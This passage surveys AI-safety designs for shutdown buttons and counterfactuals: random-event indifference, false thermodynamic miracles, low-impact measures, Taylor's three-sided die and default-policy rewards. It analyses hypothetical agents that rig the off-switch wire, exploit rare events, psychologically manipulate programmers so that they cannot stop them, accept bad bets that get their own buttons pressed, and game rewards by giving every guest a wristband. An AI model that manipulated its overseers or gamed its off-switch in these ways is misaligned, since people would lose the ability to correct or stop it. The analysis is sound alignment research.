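This also helps with the risky plan from the previous section, which starts a fire half the time and so makes the programmers press the button. Under q, the agent no longer ignores the fires, because it counts the futures in which there is a fire, the programmers press the button and the signal fails. If the fire does as much damage in those futures as when the signal works, the plan scores its true average of −40 and the agent chooses the safe plan. But the agent still won't prepare for a shutdown, because the correction cancels the shutdown utility as before.

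The lottery problem comes back if the agent can affect the wire. The agent could build a device that always presses the button and blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. A blocked signal would then guarantee a winning ticket, and the scheme would score £1,000,090 again.

An agent with only partial influence over the event can still exploit it. Suppose the wire fails by chance one time in a million. The agent can't prevent this, but it can also block the signal whenever its ticket wins. About one blocked signal in eleven will then coincide with a winning ticket, so the scheme scores about £91,000. If the wire failed by chance one time in a hundred, the same device would score just under £100 and the agent wouldn't use it. The rarer the random event, the less influence the agent needs to exploit it. Rarity also causes problems when the agent has no influence, because the agent will accept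 bad bets on the event and plan around whatever people would do if their button failed.

### The general recipe

Armstrong's 2015 post turns the scheme into a general way to define counterfactuals. The designer picks a random event X that the AI can't manipulate, makes the outcome of interest depend on X, and defines the counterfactual as the other value of X. If the AI's utility changes only when somebody presses a button and X = 1, then "what if the utility had not changed?" means "what if X = 0?" The designer can make X = 1 almost certain, so the button nearly always works, as long as X = 0 remains possible.

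This method replaces the question "What if nobody had pressed the button?" with "What if the press had had no effect?" Answering the second question may be all a designer needs to remove an incentive. But the answer doesn't describe a world in which the programmers were content and chose not to press, which may differ from the real one in many other ways.

Armstrong suggests three kinds of event: a well-defined chaotic process, a past result that somebody has recorded but not yet revealed, and perhaps something about the AI's own decisions, set up so that the AI can't access the information. They differ in what keeps the AI from interfering. The philosopher Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, distinguishes uncertainty that is the same for everybody from not knowing when a bus leaves because you haven't looked at the timetable. In quantum mechanics, he writes, no information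 exists about where a particle is before somebody measures it. With a chaotic system such as the weather in 2050, the information may exist, but nobody can get enough of it to predict accurately.

Quantum events are the safest of these options, because a more capable AI is no better at predicting them. A chaotic process is sensitive to small disturbances, so the AI's actions certainly affect it. The process is safe only if the AI can't tell how a given action would change the result, which depends on how good its sensors and models are. The AI can't change a result that has already been recorded, but it might find out what the result is.

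Armstrong describes an event based on the AI's own decisions. A computer runs the AI's prediction method to get a probability for every string of 100 binary digits, then sends the string the AI considers least likely. If strings tie, it sends the first in numerical order. Raising a string's probability makes the computer less likely to send it, so the AI seems forced to give every string the same probability. All the strings then tie, so the designers know that the computer will send 100 zeros, but the AI can't consider that string more likely than any other. Armstrong trusted this method less than a physical random event because the AI might find a way around the restriction or fail to make its probabilities exactly equal.

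### Unriggable events and effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a precise version of "an event the AI cannot influence". For an event X, let I(X) be a number between 0 and 1 attached to each complete history, giving the probability that X happened in that history. After a partial history h, the expected value of I(X) generally depends on the policy π that the agent follows from then on. X is unriggable if it doesn't:

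E[I(X) | h, π] = E[I(X) | h, π′], for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′.

The agent can still learn about an unriggable event. Suppose somebody tossed a coin yesterday and sealed the result in an envelope. If the agent opens the envelope, its probability for heads moves from 1/2 to either 0 or 1. But the agent can't choose which, so the expected value of that probability is 1/2 whether or not it plans to open the envelope. The agent can also make other things depend on the coin, for instance by betting on it.

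With this definition, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a designer can get effective disbelief by adjusting rewards alone. Let Z be an unriggable event, R the agent's reward and k the probability, given what has happened so far, that Z will not happen. One agent disbelieves in Z. It throws out the histories where Z happens and rescales the rest, so it gives a policy π the value

D(π) = E[R × (1 − I(Z)) | π] / k.

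A second agent has accurate beliefs but gets a fixed reward c whenever Z happens, and R otherwise. It gives the same policy the value

C(π) = c × (1 − k) + k × D(π).

Because Z is unriggable, k is the same for every policy. The second agent's value is therefore the first agent's value multiplied by one constant and added to another. Neither operation changes which policy has the highest value, so the two agents behave alike.

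The proof fails if the agent can influence Z, because the value of c, which was supposed to be irrelevant, can then change the other agent's choice. Suppose policy A avoids Z half the time and has an average reward of 10 when Z doesn't happen, while policy B avoids Z 90% of the time and has an average reward of 8 when Z doesn't happen. The disbeliever chooses A. If c is 0, the other agent scores A at 5 and B at 7.2, so it chooses B. If c is 20, it scores A at 15 and B at 9.2, so it chooses A.

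Disbelief is the extreme case of a more general adjustment. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong considers making an AI act as if the odds of an event it can't affect were doubled, which can be done by doubling its utilities in the worlds where the event happens. If the event has a probability of 1/3, its odds are 1 to 2, and doubling those utilities makes the AI act as if the odds were 1 to 1. Multiplying them by zero instead makes the AI act as if the event were impossible.

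Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate effective disbelief with a robot that gives out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the guests are adults, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks a guest for identification. A human checks 1% of guests at random and corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a guest without one. The robot would average about 0.50 points per guest if it gave wristbands only to guests who look old enough. It gives everybody a wristband instead, because that averages 0.99.

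The designers can fix this by making the robot's rewards count only when a human checks the guest. The robot then acts as if a check were certain. Withholding a wristband scores 0, while giving one scores −1/3 on average if the guest looks too young and 1/3 if the guest looks old enough. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, even though nobody checks 99% of the time.

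They also use unriggable events to keep people in control of an agent. Suppose one rare outside event forces an off-switch down and another holds it up. The agent gets a reward for shutting down only if the first event happened, a reward for normal work only if the second did, and nothing otherwise. The agent gains nothing by pressing the switch itself, because doing so doesn't make either event more likely. But if it finds the switch down and can't tell why, its actions can affect its reward only if the first event was responsible, so it shuts down. The programmers can therefore control the agent with ordinary presses, which don't affect its reward. This requires that the agent can never rule out both events, and that each event is independent of the reward attached to it.

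### False thermodynamic miracles

An agent with a fixed reward has no reason to do anything once it learns that Z has happened. The 2010 scheme avoids this problem because after X = 1 the adjusted utility is still u plus a constant, so the AI keeps pursuing u. Armstrong's later design, the "false thermodynamic miracle", keeps the fixed reward but prevents the AI from learning whether the random event occurred.

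A wire carries a signal through a noisy gas. Almost always the signal gets through. Very rarely, by sheer coincidence, the gas molecules erase it and write random digits in its place, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. The signal is a code of 100 binary digits, "ON", that starts a second AI. If any other string arrives, the second AI erases itself. The designers send ON, and the first AI gets a fixed utility in every world without a miracle. If a miracle has probability ε, there are three cases:

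| Event in the gas | What arrives | Probability | Do the first AI's actions affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miracle | ON | 1 − ε | No |
| Miracle | Another string | ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yes |
| Miracle | ON, by coincidence | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes |

Before the signal arrives, the first AI correctly expects ON to get through, but it gains nothing by planning for the top row. The middle row is about 10³⁰ times as likely as the bottom row, so the first AI prepares for a world in which the second AI never starts.

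Then ON arrives, which rules out the middle row. The AI still believes there was almost certainly no miracle, but the bottom row is now the only case where its actions matter. The second AI is running in that case too, so the first AI reverses its plans and correctly acts as if the second AI is on.

The first AI always assigned a probability of more than 1 − ε to having to reverse its plans, yet it did nothing to prepare. Nearly all of that probability comes from worlds where its utility is fixed. Among the worlds where its utility is not fixed, the chance of a reversal is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An ordinary agent would use resources to avoid such a predictable reversal, but this one won't use any.

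The resulting AI has accurate beliefs but acts as if a nearly certain event won't happen, then copes when it does. An AI that really believed ON could not arrive would have to explain it away when it did. The design requires that the AI can't cause a miracle or make one more likely. Armstrong recognised that someone would have to define what counts as a miracle in a physical gas, and he considered this a practical problem.

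### Comparing the world with and without the AI

The same noisy wire appears in a proposal for limiting how much an AI changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact counts. Measuring impact needs a baseline, and the natural one is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They therefore send the activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given not-X.

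One of their measures uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is a full set of values for these facts, then

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|.

An AI that took over the world would change many of these facts in the process, so it would find it hard to keep R small.

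Armstrong and Levinstein note that they could have used a causal or counterfactual comparison, but chose ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The gas makes this choice reasonable. If the designers decided whether to start the AI, its being off would be evidence of other things, perhaps that they had found a flaw or run out of money. The AI's measured impact would then partly reflect the laboratory's finances. A random accident in the gas isn't evidence of any of these things. The accident can also be extremely rare without affecting the comparison, because P(V | not-X) doesn't depend on how likely not-X is. However, people in the world where the AI stays off may simply try the switch again.

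One of their proposals lets low-impact AIs do something important by using two of them. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit it. One AI, Alice, calculates x and has to have a low impact only in worlds where a random event has kept the other AI, Bob, switched off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever she does because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the correct x has hardly any impact. Bob does the same with y. Both are almost certainly running, so the laser hits the asteroid. Neither AI can do anything else that would have a large effect by itself, such as escaping onto the internet.

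This works only while Alice can't see Bob. If they are robots that can walk around and meet, Alice has to act as if Bob is off while looking at him, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her to come up with complicated explanations and behave unpredictably. The false-miracle design avoids this problem by giving the AI a specific coincidence that explains what it sees.

### Conditional chance in philosophy

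Armstrong's definition is close to one that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 1980 and 1981. Skyrms took the probability of a counterfactual to be the expected chance, at a suitable earlier time, of the outcome given the supposition. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives the example of a lottery with 100 tickets that you decided not to enter. Your probability that you would have won with a ticket should be 1 in 100, because just before you decided, that was your chance of winning if you entered. If you don't know the chance, you average the possible chances, weighted by how probable you think each one is. Bradley gives the example of an untossed coin that is equally likely to be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. The probability that it would have landed heads if tossed is (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1/2.

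The result of conditioning on an action depends on which time's chances are used. Just before the thrill-seeking friend steps off the edge of the roof, there is no net, so the chance of death given a jump is high. If you use the chances from a week earlier, a jump is good evidence that somebody will put up a net. Similarly, on the morning of the draw, an unpressed button is evidence that the agent's ticket will win. Once the ticket has lost, pressing or not pressing the button makes no difference to that. Armstrong's random event doesn't require such care about timing, because it is independent of everything that came before. Conditioning on it doesn't change the ticket's chance of winning at either time.

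Skyrms (2013), in *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, finds that conditional probability gives the same quantity as approaches that use a function to select the relevant possible world. But Schultheis proves that Skyrms's original proposal has an absurd consequence. Suppose you could learn that an untossed coin would have landed heads. Your probability for the counterfactual would then be 1, so by Skyrms's rule you would have to be certain that the chance of heads had been 1. If you learned that the counterfactual was false, you would have to be certain that the chance had been 0. Since the counterfactual must be either true or false, you would have to be certain even now that the coin isn't fair.

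Schultheis avoids this by letting the meaning of a counterfactual depend on which facts the speaker holds fixed, so the meaning changes as the speaker learns more. A designer can probably ignore the difficulty, because the proof treats the counterfactual as a fact that somebody could discover. Armstrong's method uses only the conditional probability P(A | X = 0), which is well defined whether or not such a fact exists.

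A more important objection comes from an example in Edgington's *Counterfactuals* (2008). A traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be halfway to Paris by now." The mechanic has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and concludes that the traveller would be dead. The crash was very unlikely beforehand and had nothing to do with who was on board, so the chance of dying given boarding was tiny at the time. Yet the mechanic seems to be right. Edgington concludes that we have to take into account later facts that bear on the outcome, provided they are causally independent of the supposition.

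Conditioning only on the random event leaves out facts about what happened afterwards. This makes little difference to an AI choosing what to do before the event, since it has no later facts to add, but it matters for questions about the past. Suppose a random event determines whether anyone reads a profit forecast, somebody reads it, and an unrelated earthquake then destroys the company's factory. Conditioning on nobody reading the forecast gives the profit averaged over worlds with and without the earthquake. Someone asking what this year's profit would have been presumably wants the earthquake included. Pearl's procedure would include it through the abduction step. The random-event method can include it only if somebody adds the earthquake to the conditions, which requires knowing that the forecast didn't cause it.

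## What goes wrong when the random event is rare

The random event in Armstrong's method is a failure of the off-switch, in which the wire blocks a shutdown signal. Designers will want such failures to be as rare as possible, but the agent plans only for them and ignores the ordinary cases in which the switch works.

### A three-sided die

Jessica Taylor examined the consequences in 2016 using a small model. An AI should pursue one utility function, Ua, if its button stays up and another, Ub, if the button goes down. Ua might count paperclips, and Ub might reward shutting down. A hidden three-sided die determines whether the button works:

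| Die | Probability | Effect on the button |
|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A mechanism holds it up, however hard anyone pushes |
| b | ε | A mechanism pushes it down |
| Blank | 1 − 2ε | It works normally |

The AI can see the button but not the die. Its utility function is

U = q × [a] × Ua + (1 − q) × [b] × Ub,

where [a] is 1 if the die lands on a and 0 otherwise, [b] works the same way, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. If the die lands on its blank side, U is zero whatever the AI does. With q close to 1, the AI plans almost entirely for the button staying up, much like the indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues. Setting q to the real chance that the button stays up gives a version of Taylor and Olah's scheme for ignoring one channel. Taylor mostly uses 1/2.

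Suppose the AI can make 10 paperclips if the button stays up, and a shutdown is worth 10 if the button goes down. It could use one paperclip's worth of steel to build a cage around the button. Without the cage, it scores ε × (5 + 5), or 10ε. With the cage, it scores ε × (4.5 + 5), or 9.5ε. The cage would keep people away from the button, but in the cases that count, a mechanism sets the button's position whatever anyone does, so the AI has no reason to build the cage or to press the button itself.

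It still shuts down when a person presses the button, because once the button is down, only the term with Ub can matter. The agent that Armstrong and O'Rourke control with two rare outside events shuts down for the same reason.

The AI's expected utility is

ε × (q × E[Ua | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[Ub | do(pressed)]),

so the die imitates two of Pearl's interventions without anyone drawing a causal graph. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn the idea into an algorithm called causal indifference, which uses the interventions themselves in place of the die.

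The design corrects a serious fault in the formula for an indifferent agent. The agent on the building site left out the machines' safe stop to gain 0.01, because its correction term made up for the 1,000 it would lose in a shutdown. Taylor's AI has no such compensation. With q at 1/2, it would gain 0.005ε and lose 500ε by leaving out the safe stop, so it includes one. Carey and Everitt find that causally indifferent agents also avoid creating other agents that would ignore a shutdown command. Taylor expects the AI to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows the button's position, since it will then know which goal to use the resources for.

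### Bets that ignore the ordinary case

Pressing the button works only when the die lands on its blank side, and the AI gives those cases no weight. It therefore acts as if the button's position were unrelated to what people want. Taylor's first problem is that the AI will accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay £1 if the button ends up in the opposite position to the one the programmers chose. Let ε be one in a million, and assume that money is equally useful to the AI under both of its goals. If p is the chance that the programmers choose to press, the ticket pays with probability

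ε × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε,

so it is worth a ten-thousandth of a penny. The AI considers only a and b, which are equally likely. Among those cases, the ticket pays half the time whatever p is. The AI will therefore pay up to 50p for each ticket, and nearly all of them will be worthless.

The AI can make the same mistake without a bookmaker. If the programmers announce that they will press the button tomorrow morning, the AI should start preparing to shut down. Instead, it will keep giving equal weight to making paperclips and shutting down, because the die is as likely to leave the button unpressed as to press it. For example, it may spend the afternoon buying steel it will almost certainly never use.

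Fallenstein had already found this fault in the version with a wire. The agent goes to a businessperson and promises to get its own shutdown button pressed. If the signal gets through, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns. If the wire blocks the signal, the businessperson will give the agent ten times as much. Suppose the agent has £100 and the wire blocks one signal in a million. The agent expects to gain £1,000 because it assumes that the wire will block the signal. The businessperson will almost certainly receive £100, which makes their expected gain about £99.999.

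This deal also gives the agent a reason to press its own button, and the design was supposed to remove any such reason. Fallenstein's formula changes the agent's view of the wire only in futures where the button is pressed. Without a press, the agent would correctly expect to lose the bet, so it has to make sure the button is pressed. Fallenstein also tried a variant that avoids dividing by zero when a press is impossible, but the agent still accepts the deal.

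Any agent with effective disbelief has this weakness. Giving away its money mainly makes an AI useless, but it can be dangerous if the money goes to somebody who shouldn't have it.

### What people do when the button sticks

Taylor credits the second problem to Yudkowsky. Suppose the die lands on a and the programmers try to press the button. It won't go down, so they try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. Stopping it would reduce the number of paperclips in the only cases where the AI cares about paperclips. The AI therefore has a reason to make sure in advance that nobody would use the bombs, perhaps by manipulating the programmers psychologically.

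Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers will try to press the button. If the button sticks, they will bomb the AI before it makes any paperclips. Otherwise the AI will make 10. Manipulating the programmers so that they never use the bombs reduces the number of paperclips it makes by one and doesn't affect the value of a shutdown.

| Plan | Paperclips if nobody tries to press | Paperclips if somebody tries and fails | Average when the die lands on a |
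|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Manipulate them | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The AI chooses to manipulate people. If ε is one in a million, the chance that anyone would have used the bombs is only one in two million. But the AI has to act before it knows how the die landed, so it manipulates people in the ordinary cases too.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic. It would also leave people without a backup when they need one.

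Paul Christiano had raised a more general form of this objection in 2015, in a comment on Armstrong's post about using random events to define counterfactuals. He pointed out that these agents' behaviour is very sensitive to what people do in extremely improbable cases. If a button is supposed to work 99.999999% of the time and doesn't, people will probably panic and turn off the machine anyway. Nobody has seen such a case or practised for it, so there is little evidence about what people would do. The AI's ordinary behaviour depends on what it expects people to do in such a case, so the designers can't easily predict that behaviour either.

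### Strange hypotheses

Christiano also objected that conditioning on a very rare event can make bizarre hypotheses credible. A blocked signal is evidence for any hypothesis that would make blocked signals more common, such as that somebody sabotaged the wire, or that the AI is in a simulation whose operators block the signal to see what happens.

Let H be a hypothesis of this kind, with a prior probability of one in a million, and suppose that a block is 50% likely if H is true. If H is false, the wire blocks a signal with probability ε. Bayes' rule then gives

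P(H | blocked) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.5) / (10⁻⁶ × 0.5 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × ε).

| Chance of a block if H is false | Probability of H given a block |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% |

If the wire's random event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the AI plans almost entirely for a world with a saboteur or a simulation. It can ignore those possibilities if the chance is 1%. Christiano concluded that the event's probability cannot safely fall below some limit.

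A designer can't be confident that a wire has a one-in-a-billion failure rate either. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than bad luck. For an event with a probability of about 10%, the same correction might only raise the figure to 10.001%.

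Similarly, if engineers calculate that a wire will block one signal in a billion and it then blocks a signal, they have probably misunderstood the wire. That undermines the assumption that the event is independent of everything else, because the AI may be able to influence a wire they misunderstood. Even slight influence over a rare event is enough to make the lottery scheme viable again.

Giving the AI accurate beliefs doesn't help, because it will still plan for a saboteur if nearly all the cases where its actions matter involve one.

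A designer could define the event narrowly, as the result of one particular quantum measurement, so that cutting the wire would not count. But the AI would still have to consider simulations and the possibility that its physics is wrong. The designer could instead make the AI so confident in its model of the world that it rules out these hypotheses. Christiano warned that this can "get weird fast". For example, an AI that can't consider sabotage will need some other explanation if there is a real saboteur.

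### Making the event more likely

Christiano advised conditioning on reasonably likely events. A 1% chance is high enough to make the strange hypothesis above negligible. It is also high enough for people to plan for the event, so they are less likely to panic.

Making the event more likely also keeps the agent from giving too little weight to rewards that depend on it. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs for the wristband robot, a drink counts toward the robot's score only if a human checks the guest's age, which happens 1% of the time. A drink is therefore worth at most a hundredth of a point on average, while the robot always loses a full point for asking a guest for identification. This does no harm in their example, but if the checks happened one time in a billion, the robot would give up almost any amount of good service to avoid a trivial penalty that applied with or without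 a check.

Making the event likelier also makes an off-switch fail more often, because the left-hand column of the table above is also the switch's failure rate. To keep the probability of H below 1%, the switch would have to fail about once in 20,000 presses. If H were a less far-fetched event, such as an angry engineer with a prior probability of one in 10,000, the switch would have to fail about once in 200. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but hardly for an AI that could do serious damage if it kept running.

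Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spares. Three independent off-switches that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together only one time in a million. But if the designers make the agent indifferent to each switch in turn, it will plan for the case in which all three fail, so the spares that make shutdown reliable also make the event rare again.

A 1% failure rate does little to prevent bad bets either. If the wire blocked 1% of signals, Fallenstein's agent would still lose £89 on average in its deal with the businessperson. The deal breaks even only if the wire blocks one signal in 11, and the agent would accept much worse odds because it treats a block as certain. In Taylor's model, the bets become entirely sensible only when ε reaches 1/2, at which point the button never responds to people.

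The drawback is much smaller when the random event isn't a malfunction. For the wristband robot, the event is a routine identity check, and for a question-answering system it may be an answer that nobody gets to read. Christiano describes another harmless case in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time a system wants to act, there is a small probability, say 0.001%, that it consults a person, who looks carefully and gives feedback. Otherwise it predicts the feedback the person would have given and uses that.

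Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce that probability to zero. A person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do, and the system may need real examples to predict from. But one person can oversee many machines. If a thousand machines each make a thousand decisions a day, a 0.001% chance produces about ten consultations a day. That keeps the overseer in practice and lets the system compare its predictions with what the overseer actually does. An off-switch on a single powerful AI gives people no such practice, because they may need to press it only once.

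Armstrong proposed a way to make the event familiar to people while keeping it rare for the AI. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, the signal that turns on an AI passes through two stages. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal. If ε is one in a billion, they should put the chance that it was the second stage at about one in ten million. They will therefore treat it as the 1% case, which they have had good reason to prepare for, perhaps by committing not to switch the AI on again immediately. The AI conditions on a block at the second stage, and it can expect people to behave sensibly in that case.

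This would probably stop people from panicking, but the AI still conditions on a one-in-a-billion event, so the strange hypotheses and bad bets remain. The designer has also already accepted a 1% failure rate, and could condition on the first stage instead unless the AI can interfere with it. Armstrong ruled out using the method where a block would be extremely dangerous, which excludes the off-switch of an AI that could cause a disaster if it stayed on.

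### A failed press is not a decision not to press

Making the event more likely does not solve Taylor's second problem. In the example with the bombs, the AI compares an average of 5 paperclips with an average of 9, and ε multiplies both, so it will choose manipulation whether the button sticks once in a billion times or once in three. More frequent failures can change the result only by changing how people respond. They might press the button again instead of using bombs, but then the AI has a reason to prevent the second press.

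Taylor traced both problems to the AI ignoring the ordinary case, in which the button's position reflects what people want. The designers want the AI to plan for a world in which people looked at its work and decided to leave the button alone, but it plans for one in which the button stays up whatever people think. In the example above, the programmers are trying to stop the AI in half of those cases.

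The designers can't leave out the cases in which somebody tried to press the button, because the AI would then be conditioning on nobody trying to press it. That would bring back the lottery problem and the risky plan that starts fires. The random-event method avoids both because it includes the failed presses, but including them also gives the AI a reason to control what people do after a press fails.

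Replacing the rare event with an exact intervention wouldn't solve this either. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce an agent that people can safely shut down, but the proof assumes that the agent's best policy leaves people vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. In one of their counterexamples, a person is equally likely to want the AI on or off and, unless manipulated, asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. Manipulation can stop them from asking, and it also increases the AI's ordinary reward, so a causally indifferent AI manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they request. The person's average utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 for a shutdown. The AI does this even though it has no incentive to influence the button, and an intervention that keeps the button unpressed gives no information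 about whether the person was content or misled.

Armstrong came to agree that a random event holding the button up is not the same as people choosing not to press it. His later proposals replace the event with a default policy or adjust the AI's probabilities instead.

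## Default policies and corrected probabilities

Armstrong and O'Rourke's wristband robot is a convenient test for these later proposals because it can manipulate only the plastic wristband, not a programmer, and every quantity in the example is easy to calculate.

### Why the robot gives everyone a wristband

As before, half the guests are adults, a guest's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two times in three, and a human checks 1% of guests and corrects any mistake. The robot earns 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a guest without one. It also loses 1 point for each correction and each time it asks for identification, but asking always leads to the right decision about the wristband.

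Suppose the robot goes by looks. Half the guests end up with a wristband and buy a drink. The robot is wrong about a third of guests, and the human catches one mistake in 100, so the average score per guest is

1/2 − (1/3 × 1/100) = 149/300, or about 0.50.

Now suppose it gives everyone a wristband. One guest in 200 is a minor whom the human catches, which costs the robot a point and a sale. All the others buy a drink, so the average is

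199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, and 99% of minors get a drink, compared with 33% if it judged age by appearance. Raising the penalty helps only above 249 points, when the robot starts asking young-looking guests for identification.

The designers wanted the wristband to indicate whom the robot should serve, but the robot decides who wears one, so wearing a wristband is not an unriggable event by the earlier definition. Each of the following methods replaces it with something the robot can't bias in its favour.

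### What would have happened under a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "policy counterfactual" starts with an event X that the agent can influence, such as a guest having a wristband. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, and defines a new event Y: X would have happened if the agent had followed π₀ all along. The calculation uses the hidden state s in which the world started, which here is whether the guest is an adult. Let I(X; π₀, s) be the chance of X if the world starts in s and the agent follows π₀. After a history h, the probability of Y is

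I(Y; h) = Σ P(s | h) × I(X; π₀, s), summed over the possible starting states.

The agent uses its evidence to infer how the world started, then works out where the default policy would have led from there, much as in Pearl's three steps. The agent's actual policy appears in neither factor. The agent can learn more about the starting state but can't change it, so Y is unriggable.

Take asking every guest for identification as the default. Every adult would then have a wristband and no minor would, so the probability of Y is simply the probability that the guest is an adult. The designers now reward the robot for serving guests who would have had a wristband, and penalise it for serving the others. If the robot makes the best choice at the bar, its average scores are:

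| Action at the door | Guest looks old enough | Guest looks too young |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 100/300 | −2/300 |
| Withhold it | 98/300 | 0 |
| Ask for identification | −100/300 | −200/300 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot judges guests by their appearance at the door and serves those it believes to be adults. Giving everyone a wristband and a drink would now average zero. The robot also has no reason to avoid learning a guest's age, because better information can only improve its decision at the bar.

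An agent that can influence its own goal may well avoid such information. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to find out whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Collecting some money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The agent can ask its father, who is close by, or its mother, who is further away, and the first answer it hears settles its goal. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. They trained both kinds of agent by trial and error, and these are the scores of the policies that the agents learned, judged by the correct goal:

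| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Default-policy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but always the same one | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The ordinary agent still walks over to ask her, because only hearing the answer makes banking its goal. The default-policy agent goes straight to the money. In the second case, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it doesn't ask. Until it asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, and it takes the money, which it values at 4.9 points. In the third case, the ordinary agent asks its father because he is closer, so it follows the wrong advice half the time.

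### Choosing the default

The default policy determines what the agent ends up doing. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest two standard choices, which are doing nothing and following a script devoted to finding out what people want. Asking everyone for identification is a script of that kind. Other defaults would ruin the wristband robot:

| Default policy | Chance that an adult would have a wristband | Chance that a minor would | Whom the robot serves |
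|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone for identification | 100% | 0% | Guests it believes to be adults |
| Do nothing | 1% | 0% | Nobody |
| Give everyone a wristband | 100% | 99% | Everyone |

Doing nothing can be a poor default policy, even though it sounds cautious. A guest whom the robot ignored would have a wristband only if a human happened to check. Similarly, if a more capable AI had sat idle, its operators might have assumed that it was broken and switched it off, and we could infer little from that about what they want from a working AI.

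On the other hand, the default doesn't have to be something anyone would want the agent to do. The robot never asks for identification, which would lose it a point each time. It only estimates what it would have learned by asking. A designer could therefore choose a slow, expensive or intrusive way of finding out what people want, as long as the agent can predict the result without using the method.

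The answer also depends on how the designer models chance. Suppose the default is to do nothing, the robot withholds a wristband, and a human checks the guest, finds that the guest is an adult and adds one. The robot has done exactly what the default prescribes and the guest has a wristband, so Y should be certain. But if the model treats each check as a fresh random event, the formula gives Y a probability of 1%, because it uses the evidence only to infer the starting state. If the model instead includes a list, drawn up before the doors opened, of which guests the human will check, the formula gives 100%, even though nothing the robot could observe would distinguish the two models.

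The most serious drawback is that people lose direct control. Suppose the bar manager cuts the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink. The robot serves the guest anyway, because the guest would have had a wristband under the default. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method doesn't help people who want to control the agent through what actually happens. This matters most for an off-switch. If people press the button only because the AI did something alarming, they wouldn't have pressed it had the AI done nothing, so the AI carries on. It treats the press only as evidence about what would have happened under the default.

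### Letting the spot check stand in for the wristband

To give people real control, Armstrong and O'Rourke use two auxiliary events, like the pair of outside events in their off-switch design. For the robot, one event is that a human checked the guest and found valid identification. The other is that a human checked and found none. A drink earns 1 point if the first event happened, loses 1 point if the second did, and counts for nothing if nobody checked. The events have to satisfy four conditions:

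- The robot can't change the expected probability of either event. This holds because its actions affect neither the guest's age nor the human's choice of whom to check.
- Each event guarantees the matching state of the wristband. A guest who passed a check always has one, and a guest who failed never does.
- The robot can never rule out both events. A check that finds no mistake leaves no trace, so any guest might have had one.
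- Each event is independent of the reward attached to it, here whether the robot serves a drink.

When a guest looks too young, there is a 1 in 300 chance that the guest is an adult and that a human checks. In that case, the guest ends up with a wristband whatever the robot does at the door, and the robot earns a point for the drink. Its expected reward at the bar is therefore 1/300 of a point either way, and only the penalties affect its choice. The expected penalty is 2/300 of a point for giving a wristband and 1/300 for withholding one, so the robot withholds it. When a guest looks old enough, the expected penalties are reversed and the robot gives a wristband.

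At the bar, a guest with a wristband cannot have failed a check, so the robot can only gain points by serving them. It can only lose points by serving a guest without one, who cannot have passed. The robot therefore serves every guest with a wristband and no one else, and it has no reason to give out extra wristbands. Staff can change whom it serves by adding or removing wristbands on unchecked guests, whereas the default-policy robot would ignore these changes.

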